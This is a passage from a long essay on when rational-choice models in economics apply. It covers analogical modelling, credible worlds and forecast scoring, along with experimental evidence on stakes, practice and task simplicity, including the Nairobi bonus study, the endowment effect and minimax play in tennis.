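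The sceptics answer that an inexact theory supports only conclusions reached by a short chain of reasoning, such as that overusing antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria, because errors build up in longer chains. They also doubt that better reasoners are simpler to describe. For example, the standard method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps, and the known faster methods are more complicated. Some theorists of agency say they never needed realism, because a theory of agents as good as the theory of evolution would be well worth having.

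An anonymous comment on Alex_Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025) reproduces an exchange in which a realist argued that astronomers who expected a simple law of planetary motion were wrong about circles but eventually found one, while anyone who thought nature too messy for laws had no way to make progress. Richard Ngo, who introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" as a critic and has since moved close to the realists, replied that planetary motion is unusually easy to put into equations, and that people who study happiness or invest in new companies learn more by trying things. The commenter added that we remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the rest. Another reader answered that most experiments are forgotten too, and that abstract thinking gave us information theory and the theory of computation.

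Each side can therefore list sciences that support its view, but the lists do not show which group the study of choice will join. The anonymous commenter mainly wants the theorists to work out how people are like agents and how they differ, and this request does not depend on the answer to that question.

### What people take the situation to be

Even with a good theory, a modeller would need to know which features of a situation to take into account, and these may depend on how the people involved see it. Sugden (2023), in *Good and bad justifications of analytical modelling*, recalls a controversy he took part in. Surveys had found that people ask for much more money to give up a thing than they would pay to get it. Orthodox economists replied that survey respondents had no money at stake, and that someone who already owns the thing is slightly richer and so might value it more. Experimenters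 then used real money and allowed for the difference in wealth, and the gap remained.

Sugden and others explained it by adding a reference point to the theory. In the standard model a person prefers x to y, but in theirs her preference between x and y depends on the reference point from which she compares them. Suppose that losses weigh twice as much as gains, and that a worker's salary rises from $50,000 to $52,000. If she compares the new salary with her old one, she has gained $2,000. If she compares it with the $54,000 she expected because a colleague got it, she has lost $2,000, which feels as bad as gaining $4,000 would feel good. An employer who knows only the salaries cannot tell whether she will start looking for another job.

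This makes a hard rule more difficult but not impossible. Experimenters can sometimes control or measure how people interpret a situation. They can set the reference point by giving someone a mug before offering to buy it, and Binmore's doubts about the urn experiments led researchers to ask people whether they trusted the experimenter. Outside the laboratory, the worker has several possible reference points, and an economist who picks one after she has resigned has not predicted her resignation. The argument is therefore strongest where nobody has found out beforehand how people see their situation.

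### People who respond to the rule

People, unlike falling balls, can learn about a rule and change what they do. Suppose a tax office finds that people who claim more than $10,000 in expenses are the most likely to cheat, and it audits all of them. Once accountants learn this, the cheats will claim $9,900. A rule for choosing models could fail in the same way. If a regulator announces that it will treat any market with five sellers as competitive, a firm with three rivals has a reason to split itself in two.

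The idealised agent model predicts both responses, since the cheats and the firm are pursuing their interests. So the argument counts more against rules fitted to past behaviour than against the model. The economist Robert Lucas turned this point into a famous criticism of economic forecasting.

People's responses to a prediction do not always make it fail. Suppose 900 drivers would take a coast road on a public holiday if they had heard no forecast, and one fewer comes for every two cars in the published forecast. If the forecast is F, then 900 − F/2 drivers come. A forecast of 900 is wrong because only 450 come, but a forecast of 600 is exactly right, so a forecaster who knows how drivers respond can allow for it. Suppose instead that all 900 stay at home if the forecast is above 500 and all come otherwise. Then no published forecast can be right, because 900 drivers come if it is 500 or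 lower and none come if it is higher. Whether people's responses rule out an accurate forecast therefore depends on how they respond, which one would have to study case by case.

### Lists that never end

An economist who applies the minimum wage model to a town can check how many employers it has and whether they maximise profit. But someone can always think of another condition to check, such as whether the largest employer is about to close or is keeping staff on out of loyalty. However long the list gets, the next town may have a relevant feature that is not on it.

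Galileo's law has an endless list of conditions too, since a dog might catch the ball. Physicists can handle this because anything that disturbs the fall does so by exerting a force. The single condition "no other sizeable force acts on the ball" covers dogs, gusts and magnets, and physicists can add forces up. An employer's loyalty, a fixed budget and a misprinted payslip can all change the number of jobs, but they have no common unit in which to be added. This is the hardest of the four arguments to answer, and its strength comes from the first argument, because a wider theory would supply the unit.

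Nancy Cartwright, who used the banknote to question how far mechanics reaches, thinks this overstates physics' advantage. She holds that things have capacities, or stable tendencies to act in certain ways, but that these produce regular behaviour only when parts are suitably arranged and shielded from interference. She calls such an arrangement a nomological machine, "nomological" meaning "to do with laws". The planets are a natural example, because hardly anything disturbs them. Most other examples are man-made, such as a laboratory experiment or a battery in its case.

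An auction shields human choice fairly well from other influences, because its rules fix who may bid, when the bidding ends and what the winner pays. A model of bidders who want to buy cheaply may work well there and badly when one of them sells a house to his cousin. On Cartwright's view, the user of a model can therefore look for whatever keeps other influences out. This is still not a hard rule, because judging whether a shield is good enough requires knowing what might get through it, and that list is open-ended as well.

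### A model as one more case

If no rule is available, economists need another way to apply a model to the world. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2013) suggest in *Economic Models as Analogies* that economists often treat a model as a case, much as a doctor might remember an earlier patient. The paper presents this as a description of what economists do, not as the best method.

Their main example is George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market. Suppose cars are worth between $0 and $10,000 to their owners, spread evenly across that range, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer. Both sides could then gain from the sale of every car, but only the owner knows how good a car is. At a price of $6,000, the only owners who want to sell are those who value their cars at less than that. These cars are worth $3,000 on average to their owners and $4,500 to a buyer, so buyers refuse to pay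 $6,000. The same happens at any price p, because the average car on offer is worth only ¾p to a buyer, so nobody trades. If the owners knew as little as the buyers, the average car would be worth $5,000 to an owner and $7,500 to a buyer, and they could agree on a price in between.

Gilboa and colleagues read a model in which nobody buys used cars as a report of one case, where imaginary people with certain aims and information behaved in a certain way. As a general rule it would be plainly false, since people buy used cars every day. The model's user has to judge how similar her own problem is to that case. This judgement replaces the statement of where the model applies, which a rule would need.

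Gilboa and colleagues also hold that one case does not refute another. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. If both care only about money, the first should offer almost nothing and the second should accept, but people in experiments behave differently. On the usual view of science, these results refute the model or restrict its domain. Gilboa and colleagues instead treat the model and the experiment as two cases, and an economist with a new problem asks which one it resembles more. Her answer may depend on the sums involved, the people and the time they have to decide.

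Gilboa and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for keeping models simple. An analogy pairs each thing in the model with a different thing in the real problem, and it is perfect if everything known about the things in the model also holds for their counterparts. If the model contains k things and the problem contains n, there are n!/(n − k)! possible analogies. With 20 things in the problem, a model of three things allows 6,840 analogies and a model of ten allows about 670 billion. Gilboa and colleagues prove that deciding whether a perfect analogy exists belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. Checking whether a case refutes a rule is equally hard, because it requires first establishing that the rule covers the case.

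This explains why simple models are easy to apply, but it gives no assurance that people apply them correctly. In a model by Michael Spence, able workers get an education to show employers that they are able. A student who knows the model may use it to explain why a new lawyer in town took a five-year lease when he could have had six months at the same rent. The lease would show clients that he is good, since only a good lawyer could expect to earn enough to keep paying the rent. The analogy is easy to draw, but it may be wrong, because the lawyer may have taken the longer lease only to avoid moving again.

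Someone who only wants to find fault with an argument can use a model without any such judgement. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2018), in *Economics*, distinguish this use from prediction. The used-car model shows that a gain for both sides does not guarantee that people will trade, and this holds whether or not any real market resembles the model.

### Credible worlds

Similarity is a vague standard, and the economist Robert Sugden has tried to explain what makes a model worth comparing with the world. *Credible Worlds* (Sugden 2000) discusses Akerlof's model of the used-car market and Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling told his readers to scatter two kinds of coin on a grid of 64 squares, leaving some squares empty. If fewer than, say, a third of a coin's neighbours are of its own kind, the reader moves it to the nearest empty square where at least a third are. The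 coins usually end up sharply divided by kind, even though the rule requires only a third of a coin's neighbours to match it. Sugden repeated this on a computer and got the same result.

He thinks both models support a claim of the same form, namely that some pattern is common in the world, some cause is also common, and the cause tends to produce the pattern. Casual evidence supports the first two parts, and the model is meant to support the third. It does so as a realistic novel might, by describing a world that does not exist but could. The more credible that world is, the more confident we can be in reasoning from it to ours.

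Sugden acknowledges the weakness of this reasoning. Akerlof never states his principle exactly. He counts markets that resemble his model as support for it, and also markets that do not, because guarantees and brand names may exist to solve the problem it describes. A model's credibility may well be a reason to investigate a cause, but evidence that the cause operates in a particular city or market has to come from that city or market.

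Gilboa and his co-authors reported in 2022 that theorists like to show that puzzling behaviour is compatible with standard assumptions, however far-fetched the story required. For example, envy of other people's wealth fits a model in which parents save so that their children can win richer husbands and wives. In his 2023 paper, Sugden objects that this shows only that the story is logically possible, and he thinks the idea of credible worlds cannot justify this use of models. He particularly dislikes theorists who present such a model as an explanation but call it "merely an exercise" when someone in the audience knows the evidence. Experimenters may spend months testing the story, only to hear that its author never believed it. Sugden accepts models that are used to explore a concept and not to explain anything, but he thinks an economist who offers a model as an explanation should believe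 that it may be true.

### Why Veit rejects any general framework

Grüne-Yanoff and Marchionni, who tried to make Rodrik's procedure for selecting models mechanical, held that keeping many models is defensible only if one can choose among them. Veit (2021), in *Model diversity and the embarrassment of riches*, answers that they have this backwards. He thinks scientists need several models for almost any aspect of what they study, because no model can be general, realistic and precise all at once. He also argues that the evidence never singles out one model, so relying on one is too risky, and that policy-makers should draw on a range of models and on their own experience.

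Veit compares modellers to a craftsman who repairs all sorts of things. A general procedure for choosing tools might help an apprentice but would get in the way of an expert, who could not list everything he knows how to do. Veit allows that rules of thumb may work in narrow areas, such as forecasting the weather.

Veit's argument is convincing against a procedure that ignores context, but a procedure can take context as an input. For example, the inequality for falling bodies gives different answers for a ball and a feather because the user enters each object's terminal speed. To rule out every general framework, Veit would have to show that nobody can say in advance which facts about the context to enter, which requires the argument about endless lists. A policy-maker who uses many models also still has to choose between them when they give conflicting answers, as the two minimum wage models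 did.

### Judgement or habit?

The main objection to relying on judgement is that other people may be unable to tell it from habit. Suppose an economist has used the competitive model for every labour market she has studied in 20 years. She may have judged it the most suitable each time, or she may know only that model. Her explanations would sound much the same either way. Gilboa and colleagues report a remark by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that makes this worry more serious. He said that psychologists define narrowly where their models apply, whereas economists see examples of theirs everywhere. Gilboa and colleagues point out that economists have an incentive to do this, since each new application makes a model more popular and none can refute it.

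Gilboa and colleagues reply that similarity judgements become testable once someone commits to them. Suppose a model of the ultimatum game predicts an offer of nothing, and an experiment found an average offer of 40 per cent. An economist who thinks a new case is three times as similar to the experiment as to the model could take a weighted average and predict 30 per cent. If she gave the model three times the weight instead, she would predict 10 per cent. Either prediction could turn out to be wrong. Gilboa and colleagues doubt that this exact method suits theoretical cases, because deriving the same result twice should not double its weight. They also acknowledge that economic theorists seldom commit to such judgements.

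One can also test judgement by scoring forecasts, without asking how the judgement works. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a now common score in 1950. If a forecaster gives an event a probability p, the score is (1 − p)² if it happens and p² if it does not, and lower averages are better. Suppose three economists each state how likely jobs are to fall in each of ten towns that are about to raise their minimum wage. The towns raise it, and jobs fall in six of them.

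| Economist | Forecast | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Always uses the competitive model | 90% in every town | 0.33 |
| Knows only how often jobs usually fall | 60% in every town | 0.24 |
| Picks a model for each town | 80% or 20%, on the right side in eight towns | 0.16 |

The third economist has done better than either fixed habit, so there is some reason to think she notices something relevant about the towns, but ten forecasts are too few to rule out luck. The middle row matters because a forecaster can look skilful just by knowing how often something happens.

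Scoring therefore answers the objection when there are many forecasts and their results arrive soon. It also weakens the claim that no rule will ever be found. If the third economist keeps succeeding, others can study which features of a town led her to each model, and may be able to write some of them down. Until they do, her record is evidence about her judgement of minimum wages in towns like these, and trusting her about pensions would be a further judgement.

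## Do stakes, experience and simplicity make people behave as the rational model says?

An economist would need less judgement if she could tell beforehand how rationally people will make a choice. Binmore suggested checking whether the incentives are adequate, whether people have had time to learn and whether the problem is simple. Experimenters have varied all three, though usually one at a time, and found that some matter much more than others.

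### Paying people more

When people behave irrationally in an experiment, economists often reply that the participants would have taken more care if more money had been at stake. The game theorist Robert Aumann complained in 1990 that some experimenters used poorly motivated people and paid them "pittances". *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 studies that varied how much people could earn by doing well. Most often, higher pay did not improve average performance, but it tended to bring people's answers closer together, probably because fewer of them answered carelessly.

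Paying people for performance helps when trying harder would improve their results. In one of the studies, people tried to remember 28 checks that an accountant might look for in a firm. Those who earned money for each correct answer recalled 12.0 on average, and those on a flat fee recalled 9.8. When people only had to pick the checks out of a longer list, pay made almost no difference (16.3 against 15.8). In another study, higher pay seems to have made people less accurate. They had to predict from students' grades which students had won honours, and the experimenters gave them a formula that was right 70 per cent of the time. Unpaid participants generally used the formula and got 66 per cent right. Those who earned 10 cents a trial tended to abandon it for their own judgement and got 63 per cent right.

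Pay rarely changed average behaviour much in bargaining, trading and choosing between gambles, the tasks that interest economists most. Camerer and Hogarth knew of no replicated study in which a theory of rational choice was rejected in favour of a well-specified alternative at low stakes but accepted at high stakes.

The review is less conclusive than it sounds. Camerer and Hogarth included studies they already knew, plus those in four leading journals from 1990 to 1998, and they counted results instead of combining them statistically. If pay has a modest effect that each study is too small to detect, counting results will make it look as if pay has no effect. Few experimenters could afford very large payments, so a critic could still argue that enough money would make people rational.

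### A month's income for a right answer

In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of stakes on 1,236 university students in Nairobi, where the researchers could afford to offer a bonus larger than the median student's monthly income of about $120. Everyone first answered two questions without a bonus. They then answered two questions of another kind, and could earn either $1.30 or $130 by getting them right.

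One of the problems concerns screening for breast cancer. Of every 1,000 women screened at the age of 40, 10 have the disease. Of these 10, 8 test positive, as do 95 of the 990 women without it. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, and the chance that a woman with a positive result has it is 7.8 per cent. Most people give a much higher figure, because they neglect how rare the disease is. Some students saw the problem as counts like these, with a diagram, and others saw the same facts as percentages.

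In another problem, four cards show 3, 8, green and brown, and a friend claims that every card with an even number on one side is green on the other. The student must turn over only the cards that could prove the friend wrong, which are the 8 and the brown card. Many people turn over the green card, which cannot break the rule. In another puzzle, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 shillings, but it costs 5.

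| Problem | Correct with a $1.30 bonus | Correct with a $130 bonus | Largest gain the data allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball, and a similar puzzle | 38% | 48% | 18 points |
| Rare events, in percentages | 11% | 8% | 4 points |
| Rare events, in numbers of people | 25% | 33% | 18 points |
| Cards with numbers and colours | 19% | 14% | 3 points |
| Cards about drinkers in a bar | 59% | 62% | 14 points |

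The last column gives the top of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain. Only the improvement on the puzzles in the first row is statistically reliable. In another task, students made estimates after seeing an irrelevant number, which influenced them just as much with the large bonus as with the small one.

The students spent 39 per cent longer on each question when the bonus was large. But across all the problems, an extra minute was associated with an increase of only about one percentage point in the chance of a correct answer. Someone who doubts that the ball costs 10 shillings can check, because the bat would then cost 110 and the total would be 120. Doubting an answer about the screening test helps less if one doesn't know how to work it out. Researchers had expected the bonuses to improve performance more. Enke and colleagues asked 68 economists and students of experimental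 economics to forecast the results, and on average the forecasters expected performance to rise by about a quarter with the small bonus and by another quarter with the large one.

These students had under two hours, no feedback and nobody to ask. Outside the laboratory, a person with a month's income at stake might consult a friend or look up the method. Camerer and Hogarth similarly point out that experiments mostly measure the short-run effects of incentives, before people can acquire new skills. The Nairobi results are therefore strong evidence against the idea that people already know how to reason correctly and only need an incentive, but much weaker evidence against the idea that people with a lot to lose eventually learn to choose well.

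### Mistakes and other motives

Higher stakes do change behaviour when people depart from the model because they want something besides money. In a study that Camerer and Hogarth describe, 31 per cent of people said they would buy a juicer, some chocolate or a calculator, but only 9 per cent did so when they had to pay. People splitting a sum with a stranger also usually keep more when the money is real. When the choice is imaginary, people can give a generous or agreeable answer without losing any money.

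The ultimatum game, in which one player offers a split of a sum and the other can reject it and leave both with nothing, may work in the same way. Enke and colleagues cite several experiments in which large sums moved behaviour towards what the model predicts for selfish players. If the offer is 10 per cent, rejecting it out of anger costs the responder $1 when the total is $10 and $100 when the total is $1,000. A responder who rejects the $1 but accepts the $100 may be equally angry in both games and consistent in both, because acting on her anger is worth more than $1 to her but less than $100.

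Higher stakes therefore make it safer to assume that people pursue money, but not much safer to assume that they reason correctly. Knowing how much a firm's owner stands to lose helps an economist predict whether he will keep on an old employee out of kindness, but is of little help in predicting whether he will misread a medical test.

### Traders and their possessions

Experience looks more promising. One of the best-known departures from the standard model is the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more once one owns it. In 1989 Jack Knetsch gave some students a mug and others a large chocolate bar, and then offered to swap them. If ownership didn't affect preferences and the two groups were the same size, about half the students should have swapped, whatever share preferred the mug. Only about 10 per cent swapped.

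John List (2003) repeated the test at a sports card show, using two pieces of sports memorabilia. Fewer than a quarter of the ordinary visitors swapped, but about 45 per cent of the professional dealers did, close to the 50 per cent the standard model predicts. This could mean that trading rids people of the endowment effect, or that people who get attached to their possessions don't become dealers.

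Engelmann and Hollard (2010), in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"*, separated these explanations by giving people trading experience. They thought people might refuse to swap because they were unsure which item they preferred, or because they were uneasy about what might go wrong in a trade. So they made some participants trade in a series of exchanges and let others choose whether to trade. In a later test, those who had been forced to trade no longer held on to what they owned. Selection cannot explain this, because the participants did not choose which group to join.

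Plott suggested that practice helps people discover what they want. These participants seem to have learned something narrower, that trading was safe. Other effects last longer. List had found a year earlier that even professional dealers could value a set of cards more highly than the same set with a few poor cards added, and other researchers found that irrelevant numbers kept influencing people's valuations in repeated markets.

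Camerer and Hogarth cite an estimate that a single earlier session in an auction experiment brought bids closer to the theory by as much as a large increase in pay, which they give as ten-fold in one place and twenty-fold in another. For experiments in general, they guess that one earlier session has the same effect as doubling or tripling the pay. These comparisons are useful only for tasks where pay has a sizeable effect. If multiplying pay by a hundred barely improves people's answers to a problem, practice equivalent to a ten-fold increase will barely improve them either.

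People may also learn less than their results suggest. In an auction for something worth the same to every bidder, such as the right to drill for oil, the winner tends to be whoever has overestimated its value most. In an experiment that Camerer and Hogarth describe, groups of three learned to allow for this by bidding less. When the experimenters raised the number of bidders to six, the risk of overpaying grew, because the highest of six estimates is usually further above the truth than the highest of three. The bidders raised their bids, although people who understood why they had been overpaying should have lowered them further.

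### Where to serve

Professional sport offers far more practice than any laboratory can. In tennis, a server usually aims the ball to the receiver's left or right, and does better if the receiver expects it on the other side. Suppose the server wins the following share of points:

| | Receiver expects left | Receiver expects right |
|---|---|---|
| Serve to the left | 50% | 80% |
| Serve to the right | 70% | 60% |

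If the server always goes right, the receiver will expect it and the server will win 60 per cent of the points. If he goes left half the time, the receiver does best to expect left every time, and the server again wins (50 + 70)/2 = 60 per cent. But suppose he goes left a quarter of the time, at random. He then wins

- ¼ × 50 + ¾ × 70 = 65 per cent if the receiver expects left, and
- ¼ × 80 + ¾ × 60 = 65 per cent if the receiver expects right.

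The receiver can't push the server below 65 per cent, and no other mixture guarantees the server as much. The receiver's best mixture is to expect each side half the time, which gives the server 65 per cent whichever way he serves. When both use these mixtures, neither can gain by changing, which game theorists call a mixed-strategy equilibrium. In a game like this, where whatever one player wins the other loses, they also call it minimax play, because each player minimises the most the other can win.

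Someone watching a match can't see which side the receiver expects or look up the four percentages, but can still check two predictions of the equilibrium. The server should win the same share of points serving to the left as to the right, even if he serves much more to one side, because otherwise he would gain by using the better side more. His choices should also follow no pattern, because the receiver could exploit one.

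Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, used videotapes of ten important men's matches to test whether servers won equally often when serving left and right, as they should in equilibrium. Analysing each server and each side of the court separately gave them 40 comparisons. With a 5 per cent test, chance alone should produce about two apparent violations even if every player is in equilibrium. They found one, in the 1995 US Open final, where Pete Sampras won 61 per cent of points when he served left from one side of the court and 85 per cent when he served right.

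The players were less successful at being unpredictable, because they switched direction more often than a random process would, as people usually do when they try to be random. But when Walker and Wooders ran the same tests on data from a laboratory experiment, both predictions were much further off.

### Enough serves to tell

A test can also find no violation because it has too little data to detect one. In the 1988 Australian final, Pat Cash served 37 times in each direction from one side, and won 51 per cent of the points when serving to the left and 68 per cent when serving to the right. With so few serves, even this large gap of 17 percentage points was too small to rule out chance. It would have had to be about 22 percentage points.

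*Nash at Wimbledon* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) used nearly half a million serves recorded by Hawk-Eye, the camera system that tracks the ball at major tournaments. Win rates fitted the theory very closely for men and somewhat less closely for women, and better-ranked players came closer to it. The sample was large enough to reveal small departures from the theory, and there were some, but not among the best men. This is the strongest evidence that people with enough practice and enough at stake can behave as the model predicts.

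*Minimax Under Pressure* (2025) disputes the claim that high stakes and experience make people behave as the rational model says. It covers ten of the best servers in men's tennis between 2010 and 2015, divides their serves into three directions, and separates tie-breaks and points on which the server could lose the game from ordinary points. With the serves grouped this way, the players' win rates differ between directions by more than chance would explain, and they use their best serves more when the pressure is high. John McEnroe did something similar in the 1980 Wimbledon final. From one side of the court, he served to Bjorn Borg's forehand about half the time overall, but only 20 per cent of the time when he was one point from losing the game.

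The study combines matches, which can make equal win rates look unequal. Suppose a player wins 80 per cent of his service points against a weak opponent and 60 per cent against a strong one, whichever direction he serves. He serves 100 times in each match, hitting 80 wide serves against the weak opponent and 20 against the strong one. Altogether he wins 76 per cent of the points on his wide serves and 64 per cent on the others, although direction made no difference in either match. The researchers reduced this problem by choosing similar opponents and one type of court, but some differences between opponents remain.

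The players may also be planning ahead, which the test doesn't account for. If a serve works less well each time the receiver sees it, a sensible player will save his best one for the points that matter most. *Minimax Under Pressure* accepts that its results could reflect either such planning or habit. Either way, the theory of how to play a single point describes a top player's average results well, but it is little help to a receiver at break point who needs to predict where the next serve will go.

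Simple habits may explain many of tennis players' choices. Tang, Hsu and Huang (2004), in *Equilibrium or Simple Rule at Wimbledon?*, found that a rule using little information described many top players' choices better than equilibrium did, and that juniors tended to follow simpler rules than adults.

In other sports, professionals seem to do worse. Kovash and Levitt (2009), in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, studied more than three million pitches in American baseball and 125,000 plays in American football. They concluded that pitchers threw too many fastballs, football teams passed too rarely, and both switched too often between types of pitch or play. They roughly estimated that correcting these errors could win a baseball team up to two more games a year.

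Experts could easily go on making a mistake that loses a team two games a season. A baseball team plays 162 games a season, and an average team's wins vary by about six from year to year through luck alone, so nobody could notice two missing wins from the results. Practice should remove errors whose effects are large compared to luck, but smaller errors may persist however long people play and however much they earn.

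### Footballers in the laboratory

Tennis players might have learned to be unpredictable in general, or only when serving. In 2008 Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij tested this by having professional footballers play card games for money in a laboratory. One game had the same structure as a penalty kick, where the kicker and the goalkeeper each choose a side. The footballers, unlike students, chose their cards in nearly the proportions that equilibrium requires, so their skill seemed to have carried over from the pitch.

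John Wooders re-examined the data in 2010 and came to the opposite conclusion. If a player should choose a certain card 40 per cent of the time, but plays it 50 per cent of the time in the first half of the experiment and 30 per cent in the second, his total is exactly right but his play is not random. Wooders found that the footballers tended to compensate in this way, overplaying a card in one half and underplaying it in the other. Their totals were closer to the ideal than random choice would have produced. On these measures the students fitted the theory better.

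Wooders convincingly criticises the claim that the footballers were in equilibrium. They may still have learned something useful, since a person who gets the proportions right is harder to exploit than one who gets them wrong. But in another experiment in 2010, Steven Levitt, John List and David Reiley found that professional poker players, bridge players and footballers did not follow the theory in the laboratory either. An economist should therefore ask whether people have practised the choice in question, and give little weight to expertise in something similar.

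### What makes a problem simple?

The Nairobi students did much better on the card problem when it was about drinking ages instead of numbers and colours. In the drinking version, four cards each show what a person in a bar is drinking on one side and their age on the other, and the student has to find out whether anyone under 18 is drinking alcohol. The cards to turn over are "beer" and "16". The two versions have the same logical structure, but across all levels of pay, 57 per cent of answers to the drinking version were correct, compared with 14 per cent for the other. Multiplying the bonus by a hundred produced no detectable improvement.

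This makes simplicity seem the most important of the three conditions, but also the hardest to measure. An economist who counted the cards, rules and possible answers would rate the two versions as equally simple. One is easier because people can use what they already know, such as how to check ages in a bar. Camerer and Hogarth call this knowledge cognitive capital and compare it to a carpenter's tools. On their account, effort helps only people who have the right knowledge. Higher pay will make little difference when a task is too easy for effort to improve the result or too hard for effort to help.

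Ryan Oprea (2024) measured how much of people's behaviour with gambles comes from the difficulty of valuing them. He described each gamble as a set of 100 boxes containing money, such as 10 boxes holding $25 each and 90 holding nothing. In the gamble, the participant receives the contents of one box chosen at random. In what Oprea called the mirror, she receives the average of all the boxes, which is $2.50 in this example, for certain. People usually value a small chance of winning at more than its average payout and a large chance at less, and economists had attributed this to attitudes to risk. But Oprea's participants made similar errors with the mirrors, which involved no risk, and those who made larger errors there also valued gambles further from their average payout. He concluded that much of this behaviour comes from the difficulty of working out what a gamble is worth.

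In 2025 Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu replied that many participants had not understood the mirrors. Most had made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions. Those who made none tended to value the mirrors correctly but still showed the usual pattern with gambles, as one would expect if the pattern reflects an attitude to risk.

The criticism is serious, because someone who thinks a mirror is a gamble will value it as one. But people who pass the check may also be better at arithmetic, so excluding everyone else could exclude the people who find the averaging hard. An experiment could separate these explanations by teaching participants what a mirror pays until everyone passes, without teaching them how to work out the average. If they then valued the mirrors correctly, Banki and his colleagues would be right. If the errors remained, confusion about the rules could not be the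 cause.

If the pattern arises because gambles are hard to evaluate, a calculator or a clearer description should make people's choices fit expected utility theory better. If it reflects their attitude to risk, they will choose in much the same way however well they understand the gamble.

A measure of difficulty would be most useful if economists could calculate it before anyone chooses. Zhu, Peterson, Enke and Griffiths (2025) came closer to this with games. They collected over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 computer-generated two-player games, and trained a neural network that predicted the decisions better than the leading theories of strategic behaviour did. Using a simpler version that people could interpret, they found that how well players chose and reasoned about their opponents depended on how complicated the game's payoff table was.

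We could use a score calculated from the payoffs to judge whether the rational model applies, much as we use gt/v_t to judge whether air resistance on a falling body can be ignored. The score's scale would still have to be fitted to past choices, as the weights in rank-dependent utility are. The data also come from first attempts at unfamiliar games, so the score would need a correction for practice before anyone applied it to dealers or tennis players.

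### When the Allais pattern appears

Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko collected 81 experiments from 29 studies to examine when a famous failure of the theory occurs. In the Allais choices, many people prefer a certain million to a gamble, but choose the riskier option when neither is certain. This pattern was far from universal. It was most likely when the prizes were large and imaginary, when the middle prize was close to the top one, and when the experimenter stated the probabilities directly instead of describing a gamble in several stages. When a risky option divided its probability equally between the best and worst prizes, people tended to make the opposite combination of choices.

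The map resembles Reynolds's work on water in pipes because someone can check all of these features before the choice is made. An economist predicting a choice between small, real gambles has less reason to expect the Allais pattern than one asking people about imaginary millions. It is harder to say why, because experimenters rarely pay out millions. Large prizes are therefore nearly always imaginary, and a comparison between studies cannot easily separate the effect of a prize's size from the effect of its being imaginary. The features also describe laboratory gambles, whereas someone choosing a pension does not see a list of three prizes.

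### Levine's defence

In *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* (2012), the economist David Levine thinks critics have made too much of such failures. He argues that "selfish rationality with imperfect learning" explains most of the laboratory behaviour that interests economists. People may do badly on an unfamiliar puzzle, but they mostly face familiar decisions and can use paper, computers and other people's help.

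Levine also warns that an apparent mistake may be the experimenter's. Psychologists in the 1950s asked people to guess which of two coloured lights would flash next. If green comes up two thirds of the time and the flashes are independent, the best strategy is to always guess green, which is right 67 per cent of the time. People instead guessed green about two thirds of the time, which is right only ⅔ × ⅔ + ⅓ × ⅓ = 56 per cent of the time. Pigeons did the same. But Levine reports that a researcher who re-examined the data in 1971 found that the flashes were not independent, because each colour tended to follow itself. The best strategy was therefore to guess whichever colour had come up last, which would make two thirds of the guesses green.

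Camerer and Hogarth explain such behaviour differently. In some later experiments, people guessed the more common colour more often when the pay was higher, which suggests they had been varying their guesses to relieve boredom. Each explanation may be right for different experiments. Under either explanation, people were behaving more sensibly than the experimenter had supposed, which an economist who checked only whether they had maximised their winnings would have missed.

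Levine admits that people may need to repeat a situation 10, 50 or even 500 times before they settle into equilibrium. Outside the laboratory, someone who buys coffee every day makes 500 purchases in less than a year and a half, but someone who buys a car every five years needs 50 years to make ten.

Levine answers that people outside the laboratory can learn very fast. Before 11 September 2001, airlines trained crews to cooperate with hijackers, because most hijackings ended peacefully. That morning, the passengers and crew of United Airlines Flight 93 learned what was happening from a few telephone calls and attacked their hijackers 71 minutes after the first plane hit the World Trade Center. This shows that people do not always need repeated experience to abandon an established rule. But the people on Flight 93 had unmistakable evidence that cooperating would kill them, and the Nairobi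 students got no such evidence against their own rule.

### Testing the conditions together

How difficult a task is, given what people know how to do, predicts the model's failures better than the other conditions. A more familiar story raised the share of correct answers in the card problem by 43 percentage points. Describing rare events in numbers of people instead of percentages raised the share of correct answers by about 15 points. Practice at the same task is the next best predictor. It roughly doubled the rate at which people swapped their possessions, if it explains the whole difference between List's dealers and visitors. Practice may also explain why the theory succeeds in tennis. The effect of large payments on the Nairobi students' scores was between a fall of 5 points and a rise of 10, although payments can matter much more when the question is how far people will put money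 before other aims.

This ranking compares different tasks, but Binmore claimed that the conditions work together. Enke and colleagues raised the stakes without giving people a chance to learn. Professional tennis players have high stakes, long practice and a fairly simple choice, so their success does not show which of these they needed. Camerer and Hogarth think pay and feedback probably strengthen each other, because someone who never finds out how well she did has little to gain from trying harder.

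A better test would vary stakes, experience and simplicity in one task, such as the screening problem. Half the participants could see the problem in percentages and half in numbers of people. Half of each group could first practise on 50 similar problems, seeing the right answer after each, and half of each resulting group could earn a bonus of $130 instead of $1.30. Everyone would then answer a problem with the same structure but a different story, perhaps about smoke alarms, to show whether they had learned a method or just a likely range of answers. If Binmore is right, the larger bonus should improve answers much more among people who practised than among those who didn't.

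The experimenters would need nearly 800 people in each of the four combinations of pay and practice, or over 3,000 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a bonus helps practised people by 10 percentage points more than unpractised ones. Enke and colleagues had about 150 for each kind of problem at each bonus. The experimenters would also have to decide how to measure difficulty beforehand, so that they could not call a problem simple just because people solved it. They could give each version to a separate group and record how many got it right.

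## Do individual errors cancel out in markets and groups?

An economist predicting the price of wheat does not need to predict what any one farmer or baker will do. If some ask too much and others too little, their errors may offset each other. A model of perfectly rational traders could then describe the market well even if hardly anyone in it were perfectly rational. It would matter much less whether people like the Nairobi students could work out a probability.

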